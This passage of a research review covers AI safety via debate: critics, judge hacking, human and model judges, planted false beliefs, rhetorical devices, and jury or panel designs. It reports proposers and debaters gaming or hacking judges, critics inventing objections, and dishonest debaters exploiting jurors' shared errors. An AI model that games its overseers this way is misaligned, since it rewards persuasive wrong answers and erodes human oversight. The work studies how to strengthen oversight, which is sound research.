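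A proposer that hacks the judge does more direct damage than a critic that does, because persuasive wrong answers then get at least as much reward as right ones. So a critic that makes the judge too harsh can be bad for fairness but still better for the proposer's training than no critic.

### Does the critic need training?

A critic given instructions but no training may provide much of the benefit. The research group Arcadia Alignment tested this in a 2026 post, *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization*, using best-of-n as a substitute for training because it takes less compute. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers to each question and 50 critiques of each answer, with instructions never to concede. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, judged each answer-critique pair in a single word, and the probability it gave to "yes" was the proposer's score.

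Best-of-n selection draws n answers at random from the pool, with repeats allowed, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the pool has N answers and k is an answer's rank, with N for the best, the chance of choosing it is:

P(k) = (k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ

With 50 answers and n = 10, the chance of choosing the top one is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, compared with 2% for a random choice. A larger n therefore simulates a proposer trained more to win. The same formula applies to the critic with the ranks reversed, since the critic does better when the judge's score is low.

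The experiment covered 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On programming questions without a critic, selecting the proposer's answers more strongly for the judge's approval raised its win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding a critic reduced this judge hacking on programming and proofs. Letting the proposer reply raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. In all three areas, choosing the most effective critiques instead of random ones made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy, although with so few questions a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

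This doesn't fit easily with Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, in which critics that weren't trained alongside the proposer did no better than no critic. The length of the optimisation might explain the difference. Best-of-n can only choose among answers the model already writes, one question at a time, whereas a proposer in a long training run can discover a trick that works against a fixed critic on every question. Kenton and colleagues also found that skill at convincing the judge carried over to new problems more readily than skill at mathematics, which would make such tricks especially rewarding.

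On individual programming questions, stronger critiques helped when the critic could find a counterexample. When it could not, as on one of the ten questions, selecting the most persuasive critiques lowered accuracy.

Even the published example of a successful counterexample contains an error. The program was supposed to calculate how many random moves, on average, it takes to visit every point of a tree. The critic tried a tree with a centre and two outer points. It claimed that the right value was 4 but the program's formula gave 6, and the judge's score for the proposer fell to zero. The formula does give 6, but the right value is 5. The first move, from the centre, always reaches an outer point. If h is the average number of further moves needed to reach the other, then h = 2 + h/2, so h is 4 and the total is 5. The critic's case does break the program, but the critic gave the wrong value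 for it, and the judge, limited to one word, had no room to work out the right one.

Arcadia Alignment also noticed that a valid objection can lose because of what the critic says before it. To save money, the team didn't give the critics private reasoning, so the critics often announced several flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one. The team thinks the judge will be very suspicious of the critic by the time it raises the real flaw. Letting critics think in private may therefore help the judge recognise a sound objection.

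According to a follow-up comment on the post, averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques of an answer improved accuracy a lot, while picking the most damaging critique added little, except on programming questions with a reply. If this holds up, developers could get much of the benefit of debate without rewarding a critic for winning.

### Rewarding objections that survive a check

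Winning can also depend on evidence if the rules make evidence useful. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small Llama 3 model to debate questions about short stories that the judge couldn't read. Each debater defended an assigned answer and was rewarded according to how confident the judge, a specially trained GPT-4 Turbo, was in that answer at the end. Training the debaters made the judge 4 percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge unopposed did not improve accuracy.

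The trained debaters quoted almost twice as much of the story as before, while the consultants seemed to quote less and mostly repeated themselves. What the debaters learned also worked much more consistently than what the consultants learned on GPT-4o, a judge not used in their training. The debates used verified quotations, so a debater probably had little to gain by making one up, unlike the critics that faced Kenton and colleagues' weakened judge.

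Objections contributed little to this success. The judge was right 77% of the time in debates and 75% when it read two consultants side by side, neither of whom had seen the other's case. It was also just as accurate in one-round debates, where nobody could reply, as in two-round debates. The judge seems to have benefited more from seeing the evidence for both answers than from hearing either side attack the other.

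Elasky and colleagues recommend making attacks more useful by rewarding critics for claims that a check could prove false, such as a counterexample, instead of for disagreeing in general. Wells and colleagues suggest penalizing the critic heavily whenever the proposer can show that an objection is spurious. They also suggest that both sides give their final statements simultaneously, so that the critic doesn't get the last word.

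*Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (2026) describes a critic that can't argue with the judge and may only pick out one claim in an answer as unsupported. The answers interpret people's behaviour in video clips. A first check blocks any claim that isn't in the answer, which would stop a critic from inventing quotations. A second model, which stays fixed during training, then compares the claim with the clip and its transcript. It isn't shown the rest of the answer or told that a critic chose the claim, so confident or emphatic wording can't influence it. The drawback is that the critic can't flag important omissions.

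## Are people fairer judges than AI models, and do panels help?

People don't seem clearly fairer judges than AI models. In the main comparison, debate improved people's accuracy more than the models', but largely because people started with more mistakes to correct. Panels help when their members make different mistakes, which copies of one model seldom do.

That comparison comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), for which Carro, Mester and colleagues collected verdicts from 507 people and more than 75,000 verdicts from models. They had earlier tested whether debaters argue better for what they believe.

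### Judges who start from a false belief

Carro and colleagues tested whether debate could correct judges who start out wrong. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten discoveries and technologies that most people know little about. Which statement in a pair seems true depends on a more general belief. For example, someone who thinks nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft will probably also think that the United States only researched supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, when in fact it banned such flights. About half the people in the experiment held the false general belief on their topic.

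Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for the two statements. Each had three turns of up to 100 words. In the supersonic debate, one pointed out that Concorde was already carrying passengers, and the other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. In consultancy, the judge could ask the consultant questions. The table shows how people's answers changed.

| | Right before | Right after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
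|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% | 57.6% | 4 of 38 | 19 of 54 |
| Consultancy (80 people) | 51.3% | 48.8% | 18 of 41 | 16 of 39 |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant. After a debate, people corrected 35% of their wrong answers and abandoned only 11% of their right ones. Guessing would also have improved the group's accuracy, which started below 50%, but it would have changed right and wrong answers at the same rate. After consultancy, people switched from wrong to right about as often as from right to wrong.

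The final accuracy was still low and, with only 92 people, not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy among those who started with the false general belief rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the wrong statement.

Consultancy also made people more confident without making them more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with 58 to 68 in debate. After debates, though, confident answers were more often right. Across everyone who had read a debate, Carro and colleagues found that 61% of answers were right, compared with 74% of those given with a confidence of 75 or more.

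### Why the models improved less

Model judges read the same debates. The next table compares the people's results with those of five model judges when the models had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 11% | 35% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | 1% | 43% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0% | 43% |
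| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 6% | 63% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 6% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 10% | 18% |

Only GPT-5.2's change in accuracy was statistically significant. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned about the same share of its right answers as people did, but it lost more of them in total because it had started with far more. Its accuracy fell by six points, while people's rose by 16. GPT-5.2 and both Gemini models kept a larger share of their right answers than people did and corrected a larger share of their wrong ones.

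These rates are based on only 14 to 30 wrong answers per model, and each debate appears twice, once in each order. Most of the facts were probably in the models' training data, so the models may have recognised the true statement instead of weighing the arguments. A model that judges this way won't necessarily be fair on a question about unfamiliar facts.

Smaller models did badly. Gemma 3 4B's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, and the average accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B fell by about ten points, though both declines could be due to chance. Much of the trouble came from the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83% of the time when the true side came first and 42% when it came second. For Gemma, the figures were 68% and 27%.

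### Planting a false belief in a model

To get more model judges that started out wrong, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief. With the false belief, Gemini 2.5 Pro behaved a little like the human judges, and its accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% after the debate. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. With the true belief, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both became more accurate, so debate mostly strengthened whichever belief the researchers had assigned them.

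People with a false general belief corrected 13 of their 36 wrong answers (36%), while GPT-5.2 corrected 4%. This is weaker evidence in favour of people than it looks. Nobody told the people to keep their false belief, but each model was told to answer authentically from its assigned perspective, and also to change its mind if the debate gave it strong enough reasons. A model that kept the false belief may have been following the first instruction.

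### Why a study of COVID-19 claims favoured models

Assigned beliefs had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. Each judged several claims about the disease after a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while consultancy lowered it from 61.4% to 60.0%.

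Model judges were 69.8% accurate after debate, about the same as people. When given personas that imitated the backgrounds and beliefs of different people, they were 78.5% accurate. In the experiment by Carro and colleagues, by contrast, all five larger models were far less accurate on average with planted beliefs than without them.

The main reason is probably how closely the beliefs were tied to the questions. In the COVID-19 study, sceptics were right about 62.0% of the claims before any debate, and people with mainstream views about 64.2%. Someone who believes in masks may still not know whether a homemade cloth mask filters as well as a surgical one, so the general belief gave little away. Carro and colleagues wrote each false statement to follow from the false belief. Models with the false belief therefore chose the false statement 83.3% of the time before the debate, while those with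 the true belief were right 90.7% of the time. With equal numbers of each, average accuracy could hardly be far from:

(90.7% + 16.7%) / 2 = 53.7%

The same difference helps explain why people gained more from debate in the later experiment (16 points compared with 7). The false beliefs had caused more mistakes for debate to correct.

The two experiments also differed in other ways. Rahman and colleagues gave debaters scientific references to cite and let judges ask them questions. Their judges averaged about nine debates each, so they could practise, whereas those in the later study judged only one. Many people also already have firm opinions about COVID-19, but not about mirror molecules or exascale computers. Because all these things changed at once, we can't tell from the two studies how much each one mattered.

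They agree that hearing only one side is dangerous. When people started with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 49% still had the right answer at the end. For people with mainstream views, 22.9% of all consultancies turned a right answer into a wrong one, compared with 8.6% of debates.

Debate also made people's confidence more accurate than consultancy did. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and a judge who always reported 50% would score 0.25. People scored 0.231 after debate, only slightly better than that baseline, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than the baseline.

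### Rhetoric works on people too

People can still be unfair judges when both sides speak. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, asked 369 people to decide who was guilty in a detective story after reading a debate between two models. One debater accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, the researchers had rewritten one side's later speeches to use one of four devices:

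- anchoring the reader to an early piece of information
- logical fallacies, such as a false choice between two options
- needless jargon
- extra length

On average, using a device moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, compared with using none (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). Moving a device from one debater to the other would therefore change about 17 verdicts in 100, whichever debater was right. The estimates for individual devices ranged from 7 to 11 points, but none was statistically significant on its own.

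Ordinary rhetoric may have less effect than Liu and colleagues found, because they kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way. They also used only four stories, and their anchoring and length versions changed some of the content as well as the style.

The rhetoric was chosen for its effect on models, but it also worked on people. Adding a person to a panel of models may therefore remove fewer of the panel's weaknesses than one might hope.

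Some wrong verdicts are the debaters' fault rather than the judge's. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues traced most of the errors in debates to poor performance by the debater who was right, mainly a bad choice of quotations. A panel can't do much about such errors, because its members don't see the missing evidence either. Human judges in the study also differed less from each other in debate than in consultancy, so the outcome depended less on who was judging.

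### The arithmetic of a majority

The case for panels goes back to the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose three judges vote independently and each is right with probability p. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are, which happens with probability:

P = p³ + 3p²(1 − p) = 3p² − 2p³

The same reasoning works for larger panels:

| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 is right | Majority of 7 is right |
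|---|---|---|
| 40% of the time | 35% | 29% |
| 60% of the time | 65% | 71% |

*Violations of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* points out that when p, each juror's chance of being right, is below 0.5, a larger jury is more likely to be wrong, and a large enough one almost certainly is. The relevant p is the judge's accuracy on the claims in dispute, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy.

### Votes and discussions among people

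Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting 216 of their human judges into 72 groups of three after the experiment. The members of each group had read the same debate but never met as a panel. The accuracy of the majority vote rose from 43.1% for their first answers to 62.5% for their answers after the debate. When more confident judges had more weight, it rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Both gains were statistically significant and larger than the 13-point gain of the individuals in the groups. Some amplification is expected, because voting magnifies an improvement that takes judges past 50% accuracy. If each judge's chance of being right rises from 47% to 60%, the formula gives a rise from 46% to 65% for a majority of three. Confidence made little difference by comparison, since 65.3% and 62.5% are only two groups apart (47 and 45).

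In groups where most members started with the false general belief, the accuracy of the majority vote improved from 19.4% to 41.7%, so it was still wrong more often than right. In groups with mostly true beliefs, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 83.3%.

Discussing a debate in groups did not make people more accurate. In a separate part of the experiment, 127 people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups for three to ten minutes. Before the discussion 80 of them were right, and afterward 79 were, although their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. When people instead discussed the debate with two models, each assigned to argue for one of the statements, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could be chance.

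The final accuracies are close (62.5% or 65.3% compared with 62.2%), and the voting figures are for groups while the discussion figures are for individuals, so they don't show that voting is much better than discussion for people.

### When the judge who is right gives way

Model judges were more likely to follow the majority. Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and planted the true belief in some copies and the false one in the others. In panels of three, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for judges in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, the figures were 53.8% and 5.1%.

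Following the majority would do less harm if judges who were right kept their answers longer than judges who were wrong. The table shows how often judges in the minority switched to the majority's answer without a consensus rule. The mixed panels used five models from three companies.

| Panel | Right judges who gave way | Wrong judges who gave way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
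| 7 copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| 3 mixed judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| 7 mixed judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

In the uniform panels, judges who were right yielded more often than those who were wrong, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. The pattern reversed in mixed panels, but this was clear only with seven judges.

When a judge on a panel sees two others agree on a different verdict, it has some reason to doubt its own. This doubt is sensible if the other two are independent. But if they are copies of one model, their agreement may be little more evidence than a single verdict, and the dissenting judge may still count it as two.

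If the judges vote before they talk, any dissent is recorded. A lone correct judge is still outvoted two to one, but developers can see from the split that the case may need another look, and they can apply a rule such as the minority veto. In panels of three Claude judges, discussion would have turned about a quarter of these splits into unanimous wrong verdicts, provided that neither judge in the majority changed sides.

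Forcing a consensus reduced accuracy the most. In panels of three, it lowered the share of correct verdicts from 49.0% to 44.0%. However, Carro and colleagues counted deadlocked panels as wrong. About 16 of the 386 panels deadlocked, and the net loss was 19 correct verdicts, so deadlocks could account for much of the drop.

### Why mixed panels did better

Discussion raised the accuracy of judges in mixed panels of seven from 58.3% to 64.3%, but lowered it in uniform panels from 50.9% to 48.1%. Mixed panels may benefit because judges built on different models bring different arguments to the discussion.

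The mixed panels may also have improved because more of their judges started out right. The planted false beliefs were less effective in these panels, so 61% of their judges were right before the debate, compared with 51% in uniform ones. The majority in a mixed panel was therefore right more often, and judges who merely followed it would have improved too. The mixed judges also had varied personas, which could have contributed. Nobody tested voting in mixed panels, so it isn't known whether discussion did better than counting the same judges' votes.

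Using different models doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small models on judging whether answers were correct. The best jury of three was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points more than the best single judge, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Three judges that were each right 88% of the time and made independent mistakes would have reached about 96%. Debate among the judges didn't help. The best debating panel scored 87.0%, while its strongest member scored 87.8% alone.

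Frequent disagreement among jurors doesn't prove that a jury is useful. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) used a jury of models that was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions on 60 debates. The researchers took this as a sign of poor reliability and based their main conclusions on other evidence.

### Debaters who look for the jury's mistakes

The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists several sources of human error, including idiosyncratic beliefs, limited attention and systematic biases. Idiosyncratic beliefs differ from judge to judge, so they should partly cancel out when a diverse jury votes, but adding more judges will not remove a bias that they all share.

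Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata examined what this means for debate in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (2026). According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that a dishonest debater could win by exploiting the judge's systematic errors, and argues that a diverse jury might reduce the risk. It also stresses that a jury has to withstand the worst claims a debater could steer it towards, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

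Suppose a debater can steer the argument to any of 1,000 claims, and a judge is wrong about 5% of them. A false argument would then win on 50 claims. With three such judges who make independent mistakes, the majority would be wrong about only about 7. If all three make the same mistakes, the number is still 50. Even the panel with independent mistakes is safe only if the debater can't find those 7 claims or can't build an argument that ends at one of them. Carro and colleagues' experiment didn't test whether debaters can do this, because its debaters had fixed statements to defend.

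A jury is therefore most likely to help under these conditions:

- Each judge is right more than half the time on the claims that critics actually dispute.
- The judges' mistakes are mostly different, which researchers should measure on known answers instead of assuming it from the models' names.
- Each judge records a verdict before seeing anyone else's.
- Debaters have little chance to learn which claims the majority gets wrong.

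A jury also needs at least some members who can check the subject matter, because a group of people who can't follow a proof still can't check it by voting. *AI alignment is a human problem*, by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, lists limited expertise as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision, along with others such as biased judgement and limited attention.

*Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) proposes a system that meets some of these conditions. Model advocates debate two competing answers, either in parallel in a single round or over several rounds until a budget runs out. A judge scores the arguments against set criteria, and the advocates use the scores to refine their case. A jury of varied models then reads the transcript with the names removed. The jurors vote independently, and the judge decides only if they tie.

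Keeping the jurors apart protects a dissenter from the pressure that swayed Claude's copies, and removing the names keeps jurors from deferring to a particular model. But all the jurors read the same transcript, so a quotation invented by a critic can mislead every one of them unless a juror checks the source.
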